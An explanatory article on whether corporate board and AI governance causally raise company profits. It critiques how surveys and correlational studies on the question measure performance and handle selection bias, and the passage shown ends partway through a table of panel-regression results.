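# Does governance raise company profits? Causal evidence from corporate boards and AI oversight

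## What "governance pays" means and why a correlation can mislead

Corporate governance is how a company's owners control the people who run it. It includes the board of directors, its committees, shareholder votes, audits and executive pay contracts. AI governance is a recent branch that covers the committees, policies, monitoring and controls by which a firm oversees the AI it builds or uses. Consultancies, researchers and AI companies often say that firms that govern AI well earn more. Economists spent decades testing a very similar claim about boards, and many of their early correlations did not hold up when tested with better methods.

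*Digitally Savvy Boards*, by Woerner at a research centre at MIT, makes one version of the AI claim. It reports that large US companies with at least three directors knowledgeable about digital technology and AI had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while the other companies were 3.8 points below theirs.

That gap of 14.7 points compares two groups of companies, but a board deciding whether to recruit such directors needs to know what its own firm would have earned over the same years with different governance. Nobody can observe that, because the firm either had those directors or it didn't. Every study therefore has to use a stand-in for the missing outcome, usually other firms or the same firm in earlier years. How far to believe a study depends mostly on how good the stand-in is, but also on how the study defines performance and safety and whose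 gains it counts.

### How researchers measure performance

Return on assets is a firm's yearly profit divided by its assets. Return on equity divides the profit that remains after interest by the capital that belongs to shareholders, so borrowing changes it even when the business stays the same. Dybvig and Warachka, in *Tobin’s q Does Not Measure Firm Performance*, give the link for a simple firm that pays no tax. If debt supplies a fraction f of the capital at interest rate r, then

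return on equity = (return on assets − r·f) / (1 − f).

A firm that earns 10% on its assets and has no debt also earns 10% on its equity. If it borrows half its capital at 4%, its return on equity rises to 16%. A six-point gap in return on equity between two companies could therefore come entirely from borrowing.

Yearly profit is also a poor measure of the value of safety spending, because the firm records the cost now and the benefit is an avoided accident. Suppose a control costs $1 million a year and removes a 2% yearly chance of a $100 million loss. It saves $2 million a year on average, twice its cost. But over any five years, there is a 90% chance that no accident would have happened even without the control. In that case, a researcher with five years of accounts would see the cost of the control and no benefit.

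Many governance studies use Tobin's q instead, which is the market value of a firm divided by the replacement cost of its assets. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so q should capture benefits that have not yet reached the accounts. But Bartlett and Partnoy (2018), in *The Misuse of Tobin's Q*, point out that scholars in law and finance mostly divide by book value instead of replacement cost, and company books omit a large share of intangible assets. A firm rich in software or research therefore tends to have a high ratio whatever its board is like. Such firms are presumably also the most likely to set up an AI committee, which makes the problem worse for AI studies than for most. When Bartlett and Partnoy reran an influential governance study with a measure that corrects some of these errors, the link between governance and q disappeared.

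Even a perfectly measured q can fall when shareholders gain. Dybvig and Warachka give the example of a firm with a market value of $15 on an investment of $10, so its q is 1.5. If the firm invests another $20 and this adds $24 to its market value, shareholders are $4 better off, but q falls to 39/30, or 1.3. A manager who turned the project down would keep q at 1.5. Return on assets has the same defect, since a firm can keep it high by refusing any project that earns less than its current average, even if the project would benefit shareholders.

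The choice of measure can decide the result. In *Ownership structure and corporate performance*, Demsetz and Villalonga (2001) found a correlation of only about 0.60 between q and the accounting profit rate among 223 US firms. They also cite a 1988 study by Morck and colleagues, who found that q rose with managers' shareholdings up to 5% of the shares, fell between 5% and 25%, and rose again above 25%. This pattern did not hold when Morck and colleagues replaced q with accounting profit.

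The remaining common measure is the abnormal return, which is a share's return minus the return predicted from market movements. Suppose a share usually moves one and a half times as much as the market. If the market rises 1% and the share rises 4%, its abnormal return is 2.5%. Researchers compute abnormal returns around news such as a court ruling or a new law. Catan and Kahan (2025), in *Corporate Governance and Firm Value*, argue that this approach works better than regressions on q for tracking a change within a firm, because q adds noise and adjusts less well for the market. But abnormal returns capture only what surprises investors. If investors already expected the committee, announcing it won't move the share price, however valuable the committee is.

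### Four things that sellers call AI safety

"Governance" is just as loosely defined. Cisco (2025), which sells AI security products, acknowledges in its framework that people in the field define "AI security" and "AI safety" inconsistently. Its definition of safety covers systems that behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently" and in line with human values. A buyer of "safety" could therefore be paying for ethics, reliability, fairness or transparency, which are fairly different things.

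Product reliability means that the system does its job. A travel agency whose chatbot invents a cancellation policy, for example, loses customers. Legal compliance means meeting the rules that apply to the system, so that the firm avoids fines and is allowed to sell it. Security means keeping attackers from stealing, disabling or corrupting the system. Preventing catastrophic harm means averting rare events on the scale of mass casualties or loss of human control over AI. Most of the people such an event would hurt have no dealings with the firm.

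Academic definitions often don't follow these distinctions. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, from ordinary malfunctions to human extinction. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes researchers who reserve the term for catastrophes, and argues against any sharp boundary between catastrophic and lesser harms. That may well be right about how to organise a research field, but the boundary is still useful for a question about profit, because preventing each kind of harm brings money to the firm in a different way. Customers notice when a chatbot gives bad advice, but they have no way to notice a slightly lower chance of a disaster that has never happened.

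Reliability is the easiest of the four to sell and the easiest to confuse with the others. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Aviation can safely use an AI weather forecast that is sometimes wrong, as long as the surrounding system keeps a bad forecast from becoming a hazard. A model that follows instructions flawlessly can still be unsafe, because it will also follow a criminal's instructions. So a study showing that reliable AI products earn more would provide very little evidence on whether a firm profits from preventing catastrophes.

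### Private return and value to society

A safety measure can be worth having and still lose the firm money. For example, a testing programme might cost $1 million, save the firm $0.4 million in expected losses and spare strangers $3 million of harm. Its private return, which is what it earns or loses for the firm itself, is a loss of $0.6 million, so a manager who cancels it raises profits. Its value to everyone together, including the firm, is a gain of $2.4 million.

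The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, describes this as a market failure. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the developer does not. The report adds that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that a risky release can also damage users' trust and the company's reputation, so the long-run incentive to invest in safety may be stronger than short-run competition suggests. It said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and it relied on theory and on evidence from other industries.

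The law affects whether governance is profitable for a firm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that the public is the most exposed party in aviation, medicines and nuclear power, as it is in AI, but that manufacturers and regulators in those industries are responsible for prevention. Mandatory standards and liability close the gap between exposure and responsibility there, while for AI such mechanisms are new or missing. If a court made the firm in the example above pay for the $3 million of harm, the same programme would turn from a loss into a profit. Any measured private return therefore depends on the legal setting in which it was measured.

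In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models how these incentives might be divided along a supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The model's errors can damage the agencies' reputations or lead to fines, and both the provider and the agencies can reduce errors by paying for more safety training. The provider gains from a safer model only through the access fee. Because it bargains over that fee with each agency, it collects only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription and do some safety training of their own. Suppose also that the provider can bargain for half the benefit, and that quadrupling its safety data doubles the benefit from that data. Under Tsoy's formulas, the provider then invests about a quarter of what would maximise the whole chain's joint profit.

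The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more than the joint optimum, because an agency with lower accident costs takes business from its competitors. With two agencies whose services are halfway to being interchangeable, the formulas imply that a quarter of what one gains by cutting its accident costs comes out of the other's profit. This makes it hard to draw conclusions from comparing firms, because safer agencies could earn more than their rivals even if the whole industry would earn less with everyone investing. The model covers everyday errors that shrink predictably with more training data, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

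### How useless oversight can look profitable

Suppose now that a researcher has settled on return on equity and on one well-defined kind of oversight. Half of all firms are strong and earn 18% on equity. The other half are weak and earn 8%. Oversight has no effect on anyone's profit, but 70% of the strong firms adopt it and only 30% of the weak ones do. Among 100 firms the numbers come out like this:

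| | Firms earning 18% | Firms earning 8% | Average return on equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With oversight | 35 | 15 | 15% |
| Without oversight | 15 | 35 | 11% |

Adopters earn four points more than the rest, and the whole gap comes from which firms adopted. Collecting more data won't remove this bias, because with 100,000 firms the researcher would find the same four-point gap and be more confident in it.

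There are several possible explanations for that table. One is that the strong firms' profits pay for the oversight. A company with cash to spare hires an ethics officer, and a struggling one puts it off. This is reverse causation. Performance affects governance, which is the opposite of the study's assumption. Demsetz and Villalonga describe a version of it for share ownership. Managers who know that good results are coming have a reason to buy their own company's stock, and researchers may later attribute the good results to the managers' large holdings.

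A third factor may also drive both governance and profits. Big firms, for example, may have more elaborate committees and also earn more, perhaps because they have market power. Size is then a confounder. A researcher who can measure size can compare firms of similar size. Comparing like with like removes the entire gap in the table above, where adopters and non-adopters both earn 18% within the strong group and 8% within the weak group. Skilled management would confound the comparison in the same way, but no database records it.

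Selection is the more general problem, because firms choose whether to adopt oversight for reasons related to their prospects. Selection can also hide a benefit. Suppose oversight adds two percentage points to return on equity, but firms adopt it mainly when they are in trouble, so that 70% of weak firms and 30% of strong ones have it. Adopters then average 13% and the others 15%. The policy helps but looks harmful, just as hospitals look harmful if you compare the health of people inside them with that of people outside.

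Economists call these problems endogeneity, meaning that firms choose their governance for reasons also tied to their performance. The statistical methods that try to remove the resulting bias start from this premise.

### Firms that choose their governance well

The table assumed that firms adopt oversight for no good reason, but correlations can also mislead when firms choose sensibly. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) shows why with an example of two firms. Each firm's profit rises and then falls as some feature of governance, such as board size, increases, and each firm has chosen the level where its own profit peaks. A line drawn through the two peaks slopes, even though changing that feature would lower either firm's profit.

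A small formula shows the same thing. Let a stand for a firm's need for governance, g for the amount it has, and let

profit = a·g − g²/2.

Each extra unit of governance adds a − g to profit, so governance raises profit until g equals a and lowers it after that. A low-need firm, with a = 2, chooses g = 2 and earns 4 − 2 = 2. A high-need firm, with a = 4, chooses g = 4 and earns 16 − 8 = 8. A researcher who plots the two firms sees profit rise by 3 for each unit of governance, and might advise the low-need firm to copy the high-need one. Following that advice would reduce the low-need firm's profit from 2 to 2·4 − 16/2 = 0.

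Even the sign of the slope is uninformative here. If the low-need firm earned another 6 of profit from a source unrelated to governance, such as a patent, both firms would earn 8 and governance would seem not to matter. If the patent were worth 10, the low-need firm would earn 12 and governance would seem to reduce profit. In all these cases, each firm already has its most profitable amount of governance, and either increasing or decreasing it would lower profit.

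Demsetz and Lehn (1985), in *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, tested this reasoning on share ownership. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had argued in the 1930s that when thousands of small shareholders own a company, nobody controls its managers and profits suffer. Demsetz and Lehn replied that shareholders accept looser control when they get something for it, such as cheaper capital. In their sample of 511 large US corporations, the five biggest shareholders together held between about 1% and 87% of the stock. Ownership was more concentrated where profits were unstable, which makes managers harder to judge from outside, and more dispersed in larger firms and in regulated utilities and banks. If owners chose concentration by weighing its advantages against its disadvantages, Demsetz and Lehn expected it to be unrelated to profit. None of their three measures of concentration was significantly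 related to average return on equity from 1976 to 1980. Demsetz and Villalonga later separated managers' holdings from those of the largest shareholders in part of the same sample, treated both as chosen, and again found no significant effect on performance.

Boards raise a further complication, because the chief executive has a say in who sits on them. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models the board as the outcome of a bargain. The directors observe a first period of profits and update their opinion of the chief executive's ability. They can then dismiss the chief executive, or negotiate over pay and who fills the vacant seats. Later, the board decides whether to put effort into learning more about the person in charge, and a more independent board is more likely to do so. Chief executives want to keep their jobs, so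 they prefer directors who will monitor them less closely.

A chief executive with good results is difficult to replace and can ask for concessions. Adams and colleagues explain that the directors would rather concede some independence than money. The directors already think their independence is about right, and a small reduction from the best level does little harm, whereas an extra dollar of salary costs a full dollar. Success therefore leads to a less independent board. An analyst who later finds high profits at companies with less independent boards might conclude that independence lowers profits, even though the high profits came first.

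There is decent evidence for this bargaining, but it explains only part of how boards are structured. Graham, Kim and Leary (2017), in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, followed US firms from 1920 to 2011 and found that board independence rises when a new chief executive arrives, then declines over that person's tenure, faster after superior performance. The effect was small, and much weaker than boards' tendency to stay as they are. Linck, Netter and Yang (2005), in *The Determinants of Board Structure*, studied nearly 7,000 firms and found that the costs and benefits of monitoring and advice explained up to 45% of the variation in board structure. The rest could reflect unmeasured needs, or habit and error.

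How much of it is error matters because the argument that forced changes must hurt assumes that firms had chosen well to begin with. Adams and colleagues argue that competition should eliminate arrangements that are bad for known reasons, though they grant that the fittest firm need not be optimal. Graham and colleagues give a reason not to rely too heavily on competition. They found that share prices rose when powerful chief executives died in office, as one would expect if some of them had become too entrenched to remove. Competition also takes time to eliminate bad arrangements, and AI committees have existed for only a few years.

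Suppose the chief executive of the high-need firm has bargained oversight down from 4 to 2. The firm earns 4·2 − 2 = 6 when it could earn 8. A law requiring g = 4 everywhere would raise its profit by 2 but lower the low-need firm's profit by 2, so a study of both firms would find an average effect of zero.

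## Surveys and company comparisons that link AI governance to profit

Many of the figures people cite as evidence that AI governance raises profits come from firms that sell advice about it. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries, all at companies with over $1 billion in yearly revenue. Executives whose companies monitor their AI systems in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings.

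These percentages compare shares of respondents, not amounts of money. Overall, 54% of executives reported a boost to revenue growth. If half of all the executives surveyed had real-time monitoring, a 34% higher likelihood would mean about 62% of that half reported better growth, compared with about 46% of the rest. An executive whose company grew slightly faster counts as much as one whose company doubled its growth.

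The same person also describes both the company's governance and its results. Some people give more positive answers than others, and this alone can produce a correlation. Suppose half the executives say yes to any flattering question 75% of the time, the other half say yes 35% of the time, and monitoring has no effect on revenue. The executives who report monitoring will then come mostly from the first half, so about 62% of them will report better revenue growth, compared with 46% of the other executives. That is almost exactly EY's gap. EY's respondents may not have answered like this, but the published figures are consistent with it.

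EY also found that 99% of the companies had lost money through AI-related risks and 64% had lost more than $1 million. It presents these losses as a reason to invest in controls. But the average company had already adopted seven of the ten responsible-AI measures in the survey, so nearly every company had both governance and losses. EY would have to compare the size of the losses at companies with more and fewer measures to learn whether governance prevents losses. The respondents also may not know their own controls well. When EY asked them to pick the right controls for five AI risks, only 12% on average answered correctly.

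EY's global release said that responsible AI was "correlated" with good performance. Six days later, a UK release from EY (2025) had the headline "Responsible AI governance boosts business performance". It said that British respondents with an AI oversight committee reported "35% more revenue growth", although elsewhere it described such companies as more likely to report an improvement. EY appears to have presented a difference in how many respondents reported growth as a difference in how much revenue grew. The British sample also had only 100 people, half of whom reported revenue growth. If half of the sample had a committee, a gap this large would appear by chance about 13% of the time.

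### Companies that use more AI

Grant Thornton, another accounting and advisory firm, surveyed 950 business leaders in February and March 2026. In its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), 58% of leaders whose companies had fully integrated AI reported revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those whose companies were still piloting it. The firm attributes the gap largely to accountability and governance.

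But the two groups differ in how much AI they use. A company that uses AI throughout its business has far more opportunities to earn revenue from it than one with a pilot project, however well either governs it. Governance comes into the comparison only because it rises with adoption. Among leaders of fully integrated companies, 74% were very confident they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days, compared with 7% of those at the pilot stage. A fairer test would compare well-governed and badly governed companies at the same stage of adoption.

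Grant Thornton describes its groups as "the same organizations at different stages of the same journey", but it surveyed them only once, so it compared different companies rather than following any of them from one stage to the next. Some of today's pilots may never expand. The survey also can't establish the order of events, so it doesn't support the firm's statement that successful companies built governance first.

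A second article, Grant Thornton's *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits*, does sort companies by governance. It counts a board as strong if it has taken part in AI briefings, set expectations for AI policy, and made AI risk part of its regular oversight. Of all respondents, 11% had such a board. Of those respondents, 34% said their AI was not underperforming, compared with 8% of the whole sample. The whole sample includes the companies with strong boards, so the figure for the other companies must be about 5%, which makes the gap wider than the article suggests.

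General optimism probably doesn't explain all of this gap, because leaders with strong boards were also more likely to blame AI failures on insufficient training (40% compared with 31%). But their companies were twice as likely to have fully integrated AI, so adoption may still explain part of the gap. The audit question is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the leaders had to guess how they would do on an audit for which, as Grant Thornton acknowledges, no widely accepted standard exists.

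The wording again became stronger in places. A Grant Thornton press release is headed "Strong governance drives stronger results", but the partner it quotes says "correlated". Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* presents the same 58% and 15% as the benefit of having a complete AI strategy. In Grant Thornton's *Insurance insights* (2026), 52% of insurers report revenue growth from AI, which Grant Thornton's *Private equity insights* (2026) changes to "52% revenue growth". Insurers fit the firm's argument poorly, because their reported AI revenue is among the strongest of any sector but only 24% are fully confident in their AI controls, about the same as in the survey as a whole.

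### MIT's changing definition of a savvy board

The MIT comparison of company boards avoids the problem of one person answering both questions, because it takes profits from financial databases and directors' skills from their biographies. In the first version, in 2019, Woerner and colleagues chose 275 keywords and phrases that suggested digital knowledge and used machine learning to score the biographies of directors at US-listed companies. Companies with at least three "digitally savvy" directors performed about 30% better than the others on several measures. Companies with one or two did no better, so the three-director threshold seems to have come from the performance data.

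In 2024 the researchers applied the same keywords to current boards and found no significant link with performance. They then wrote a new list focused on newer technologies, drawing on the centre's own research and one author's experience on boards. It had 31 base words, including "AI", "privacy technology" and "technology ethics", or 162 with variants. With this list, they found the premium again.

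| Keywords | Boards examined | Boards that counted as savvy | Link with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 list | 2019 | 24% | About 30% better on several measures |
| 2019 list | 2024 | 72% | None that was statistically significant |
| 2024 list | 2024 | 26% | Return on equity 14.7 points higher |

The last row covers 2,788 companies and 28,779 directors. The two figures behind the 14.7-point gap are one finding, because if 26% of companies are 10.9 points above the average, the other 74% must be about 3.8 points below it. The second figure is therefore not separate evidence that companies without such directors are in trouble.

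Woerner's explanation is that digital knowledge gave companies an edge in 2019 because it was rare, but most boards then acquired it, and by 2024 AI knowledge gave the edge instead. This is plausible, since a skill can lose its competitive value as it spreads. Woerner now calls digital knowledge "table stakes", the minimum a company needs to compete. If so, the 28% of companies that still lacked it in 2024 should have fallen behind, but the researchers found no significant difference.

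The rival explanation is that successful companies recruit directors with fashionable skills because they can afford the most sought-after people. Directors can also add "AI" to their biographies without learning much about it. The MIT data fit this explanation quite well. Companies with savvy boards had an average market value $15.5 billion above their industry's average, while the others were $5.4 billion below. Woerner notes that companies with savvy boards are probably larger, but the comparison adjusts only for industry. The biographies and the financial data also cover the same period, from 2021 to early 2024, so the comparison doesn't show whether the directors joined before the companies became more profitable.

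Both explanations predict that an old list will stop identifying more profitable companies once most boards match it, and that a list of newer terms will identify them again. The history of the two lists therefore can't show which explanation is right. It would help to know whether the companies were already unusually profitable before their AI-savvy directors joined.

A separate problem is that the researchers replaced the first word list after it had failed. A researcher who tries 20 independent definitions on data with no real pattern has a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance test. Woerner reports only two lists and had a sensible reason to update the first, but readers can't know whether the researchers would have tried a third if the second had failed too. The headline measures also changed. In the 2019 article on the first study, *It Pays to Have a Digitally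 Savvy Board*, Banner reported better revenue growth, return on assets and growth in market value, whereas the 2024 results are for return on equity and the level of market value. The researchers could remove most of this doubt by keeping the 162 words fixed and testing them on profits from later years.

It is also unclear how much the directors know about AI. Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood, in *Enhancing AI Governance*, looked for directors with professional or academic experience in AI at 1,120 large and mid-sized companies in developed countries, and found 286 among 14,528 people, or 2%. Business Chief (2026) cites a similarly low 2.7% for disclosed AI expertise among directors of companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US firms. For 26% of MIT's boards to have three savvy directors each, at least about 7% of all directors must qualify. The samples differ, but most of MIT's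 savvy directors are probably people who have worked around new technology, not AI specialists.

Later articles mention few of these doubts. *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*, the researchers' own article for managers (by Weill, Woerner and Banner), makes a causal claim in its title. A news page from MIT's Sloan business school says that such boards are "helping some companies outperform others". McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* cites the result without a caveat to support its advice that boards should learn about AI. It also changes "3.8 percentage points" below average to "3.8 percent". If an industry's average return on equity is 15%, 3.8 percentage points below average is 11.2%, but 3.8 percent below average is 14.4%. CFI.co's *Boards and AI* (2026) is more careful and calls the figure "adjacent evidence rather than direct proof", though it still takes the figure to point in the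 same direction.

### Academic studies

Academic researchers face the same difficulty, because companies that govern AI differ from other companies in ways that also affect their value. ISS-Corporate (2026) found that 24% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI policies or frameworks in 2025, compared with 6% of the Russell 3000, a much broader index. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) describes a review of more than 3,000 US companies, only 245 of which disclosed any board oversight of AI. Disclosures about AI governance were concentrated in a few industries.

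Companies that use more AI also tend to have a higher Tobin's q. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found this pattern between 2016 and 2025 among both technology companies and others. Technology companies had a higher average q at every level of adoption. The paper warns that companies with better growth prospects may be more likely to adopt AI. A study that links AI committees to q could reflect the same pattern.

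Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, measured how much executives talk about responsible AI by building a 480-word dictionary and applying it to 2,452 transcripts of S&P 500 companies' calls with investors from 2011 to 2021. They then linked the results to patents. Companies whose executives talked more about responsible AI later produced more patents, and more influential ones. This effect was stronger in low-technology industries, which counts somewhat against the idea that the effect only reflects the success of technology companies.

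However, the study measures talk about responsible AI and patents, not oversight of AI or profits. A company that is building a lot of AI is likely to file more patents, and its executives have more reason to discuss both the benefits and the risks of AI. The study is useful evidence that concern for responsibility doesn't have to reduce innovation, but it provides little evidence about whether a company would earn more by adding controls.

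In *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese listed companies with more patents for "human-centric" AI had lower idiosyncratic risk, which is how much a share's monthly return fluctuates after removing the part explained by market-wide factors. They used 16,461 yearly company observations from 2015 to 2023, and had a language model search about 2.8 million patents for AI designed around human needs, ethical management and responsible use.

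Liu and colleagues adjusted for industry, year and company characteristics such as size, debt and profitability. They also matched companies with many human-centric AI patents to similar companies with few, and repeated the analysis with a one-year lag. These steps account for the differences they measured, but they did not compare each company with itself over time, and no outside event pushed some companies to file such patents. They also did not adjust for research spending or the total number of AI patents, so the result might reflect a company's general technical strength rather than human-centric AI.

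The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because at most 4.5% of the observations, or about 740, can have had any human-centric AI patent. The patent measure, which is the logarithm of one plus the number of patents, averaged only 0.031, and a single patent gives a value of 0.69. The size of the effect is unclear, because the main estimate of −0.024 shrinks to −0.0026 when the researchers add one more market factor to their risk measure, a surprisingly large change for such a small adjustment. Steadier share prices don't amount to higher profits, and investors who hold many different shares can average out most idiosyncratic risk. Liu and colleagues call for follow-up studies that use policy changes, governance announcements or AI incidents.

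Most research on responsible AI in companies has not studied profit. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews can show why people ignore a review process, for example, but they can't measure its effect on profit.

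### What happened when outsiders checked a similar claim

The consultancy McKinsey has made a similar argument about diversity for about a decade. Its *Diversity matters even more* (2023) covers 1,265 companies in 23 countries and reports that those in the top quarter for ethnic diversity among executives were 39% more likely to outperform financially than those in the bottom quarter. It describes the "most compelling business case yet" for diversity.

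Green and Hand (2021), in *Diversity matters/delivers/wins revisited in S&P 500® firms*, set out how McKinsey's earlier reports reached such figures. McKinsey's researchers sorted executives into ethnic groups by their names and photographs and gave each company a score,

diversity = 1 − (H − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N),

where N is the number of groups and H is the sum of the squares of each group's share. A team from a single group scores 0 and a team spread evenly over all the groups scores 1. With eight groups, a team of ten that has eight members from one group and two from another scores 0.37. McKinsey then ranked the companies by score and counted how many in the top and bottom quarters had a profit margin above the median for their industry and country.

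In the 2015 report, 61% of US and Canadian companies in the top quarter outperformed, compared with 41% in the bottom quarter. Green and Hand repeated the test with S&P 500 companies, using profits from 2015 to 2019 and the executives in place in mid-2020. They found that 54.0% of the top quarter outperformed, compared with 51.2% of the bottom quarter. They also tested other performance measures, such as sales growth and return on equity. Of 40 tests, 37 showed no significant relation, one showed a positive relation and two showed a negative one.

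This doesn't prove there is no correlation. With about 125 companies in each group, the 2.8-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. That is hard to reconcile with the 20-point gap in McKinsey's 2015 report, but a 10-point gap is still possible. Green and Hand also used a different set of companies, because McKinsey's sample is anonymous, so outsiders can't rerun the original analysis.

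Green and Hand's criticism of the timing is harder to answer. McKinsey measured profits over several years but identified the executives only at the end. The 2015 report, for example, compared executives listed in 2014 with profits from 2010 to 2013. Executives hired in 2014 can't have raised profits in 2010, but a profitable company may have had more time and money to spend on diversity. Green and Hand's replication had to follow the same order, and the published version, *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, calls this aspect of McKinsey's tests erroneous.

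A follow-up by Bermiss, Green and Hand tested whether the diversity of a company's executives predicted its later performance. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Diverse Leadership Teams Produce Better Performance?*, they recorded the executives of S&P 500 companies in five different years and looked at performance in the following financial year. Nine measures of diversity and six measures of performance gave 270 tests over the five years. Diversity predicted performance in just under 5% of them, about what chance alone would produce.

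McKinsey told Chicago Booth that it stood by its findings and had always been clear that they showed "correlation, not causation". But in 2018 Vivian Hunt, then a senior partner at McKinsey, had said that leading companies were pursuing diversity because it was "driving real business results".

The MIT finding should be easier to check than McKinsey's, because it covers US-listed companies above a known revenue threshold and uses commercial databases that other researchers can buy. Anyone with the full list of 162 keywords could score the boards as they stood in 2021 and see how profitable the companies were in later years.

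## Panel and instrumental-variable studies of boards

Research on corporate boards also began by comparing companies with one another, and some of the early patterns looked strong. Yermack (1996), in *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, studied 452 large US industrial companies between 1984 and 1991 and found that those with smaller boards had a higher Tobin's q. The pattern remained after Yermack adjusted for company size, industry, insiders' shareholdings and growth opportunities. An earlier working paper, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, used 792 companies and found the association among boards of four to ten directors, with little further difference above ten. A plausible explanation was that large groups are harder to coordinate and may monitor managers less closely.

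In the 2002 published version of *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (1998), which covered 934 US companies, Bhagat and Black found that companies with more independent boards performed no better and, if anything, worse. The paper challenged a belief held by many investors and commentators that a good board consists almost entirely of people from outside the company. Boards also tended to be more independent after poor performance, so the weak results may have come before the independent directors.

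### Shareholder rights and share returns

In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003) counted how many of 24 provisions that hinder takeovers applied to each of about 1,500 large US companies. Having fewer provisions makes it easier for shareholders to sell to a bidder who will replace bad managers. An investor who bought the companies with the fewest provisions and bet against those with the most would have earned an abnormal return of about 8.5% a year in the 1990s. In *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2013) found that the same strategy earned no abnormal return from 2000 to 2008.

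Bebchuk and colleagues think investors in the 1990s underestimated companies with strong shareholder rights and were repeatedly surprised by their good profits. By the early 2000s, in their view, investors were paying far more attention to governance, so share prices already reflected the difference. They report that earnings news from these companies surprised investors more positively than news from other companies until the early 2000s, but not afterwards. The companies also kept their higher q, as one would expect if investors had come to value them correctly.

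Other researchers doubt that governance produced the original returns. Core, Guay and Rusticus (2006) found that companies with weak shareholder rights earned lower profits, but that analysts had expected this, so surprise is unlikely to explain the returns. Johnson, Moorman and Sorescu (2009) noted that companies with strong and weak rights were concentrated in different industries. Once they adjusted for industry, they found no significant abnormal return, even in the 1990s.

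The size of the return is another reason to doubt that learning explains all of it. A gap of 8.5% a year for a little over nine years more than doubles one group's value relative to the other's. If learning explained the whole gap, investors must have started the decade valuing companies with strong shareholder rights at less than half their proper worth relative to the rest, which seems a large error to attribute to takeover rules.

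Even if investors did learn that companies with strong shareholder rights were worth more, the rights may not have been the cause. A company with a bad score also couldn't tell from the index which provision to drop. Such indices reduce the many dimensions of governance to a single number (Bhagat, Bolton and Romano, 2007). Atanasov and Black (2015), in *Shock-Based Causal Inference in Corporate Finance and Accounting Research*, point out that some elements of an index may matter while others don't, and that some may substitute for each other.

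### Comparing a firm with itself

Researchers tried to get past such comparisons by following the same firms for several years, which produces what economists call a panel. The usual regression is

y_it = α + β·X_it + γ·Z_it + η_i + ε_it.

Here y is the profit of firm i in year t, X describes its board, and Z contains other measured characteristics such as size and debt. η_i stands for all unchanging features of the firm that affect profit, such as a favourable location, and ε_it is whatever remains. The researcher wants to know β, the effect of the board. This version is static because it leaves out earlier profits.

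Fixed effects remove η_i, which is the same every year, by subtracting each firm's own average from every variable. The regression then relates each firm's better and worse years to changes in its board. This removes any confounder that stays constant, but Atanasov and Black note that it does not remove those that vary over time. A new chief executive, for example, might reform the board and improve the products in the same year. Governance also changes slowly at many firms, so there is often little variation within a firm from which to estimate an effect.

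A less obvious problem arises when past profit affects today's board. Suppose boards have no effect at all, and every firm earns either 8% or 12% on its assets in each period, with equal chances. After a good period the chief executive gets rid of one independent director, and after a bad one the shareholders insist on an extra one. There are four equally common histories:

| Profit in first period | Change in independent directors | Profit in second period | Change in profit |
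|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | −1 | 12% | 0 |
| 12% | −1 | 8% | −4 points |
| 8% | +1 | 12% | +4 points |
| 8% | +1 | 8% | 0 |

Profit rose by two points on average at firms that added a director and fell by two points at firms that lost one. A fixed-effects regression would estimate an effect of two points per director, although the true effect is zero. Profits were only moving back towards their average after an unusually good or bad period.

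Wintoki, Linck and Netter, in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, derive a formula for this bias. If boards have no effect, the regression picks up a spurious covariance between governance and profit of

−λσ²(T − 1)/T²,

where λ is the change in governance that follows from one extra unit of profit in the previous period, σ² is the variance of profit, and T is the number of periods. The minus sign means that the bias runs in the opposite direction to the boards' response. If good profits lead to fewer independent directors, fixed effects will make independence look profitable. The bias fades as the panel gets longer, because (T − 1)/T² is 0.25 with two periods, 0.12 with seven and 0.03 with thirty. Most governance panels are short.

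### Adding past profit

To see how much earlier profits matter in practice, Wintoki and colleagues assembled data on about 6,000 US firms from 1991 to 2003, with one observation every two years. In any two-year period about half of the firms changed the size of their board, so there was a fair amount of variation to study. They compared the static regression with a dynamic one, which includes return on assets from two and four years earlier:

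y_it = α + κ₁·y_i,t−2 + κ₂·y_i,t−4 + β·X_it + γ·Z_it + η_i + ε_it.

The κ terms measure how far profit persists, so β now reflects differences between firms with similar recent profits. These are the coefficients they found, with an asterisk for those that were statistically significant:

| Regression | Board size (logarithm) | Share of independent directors |
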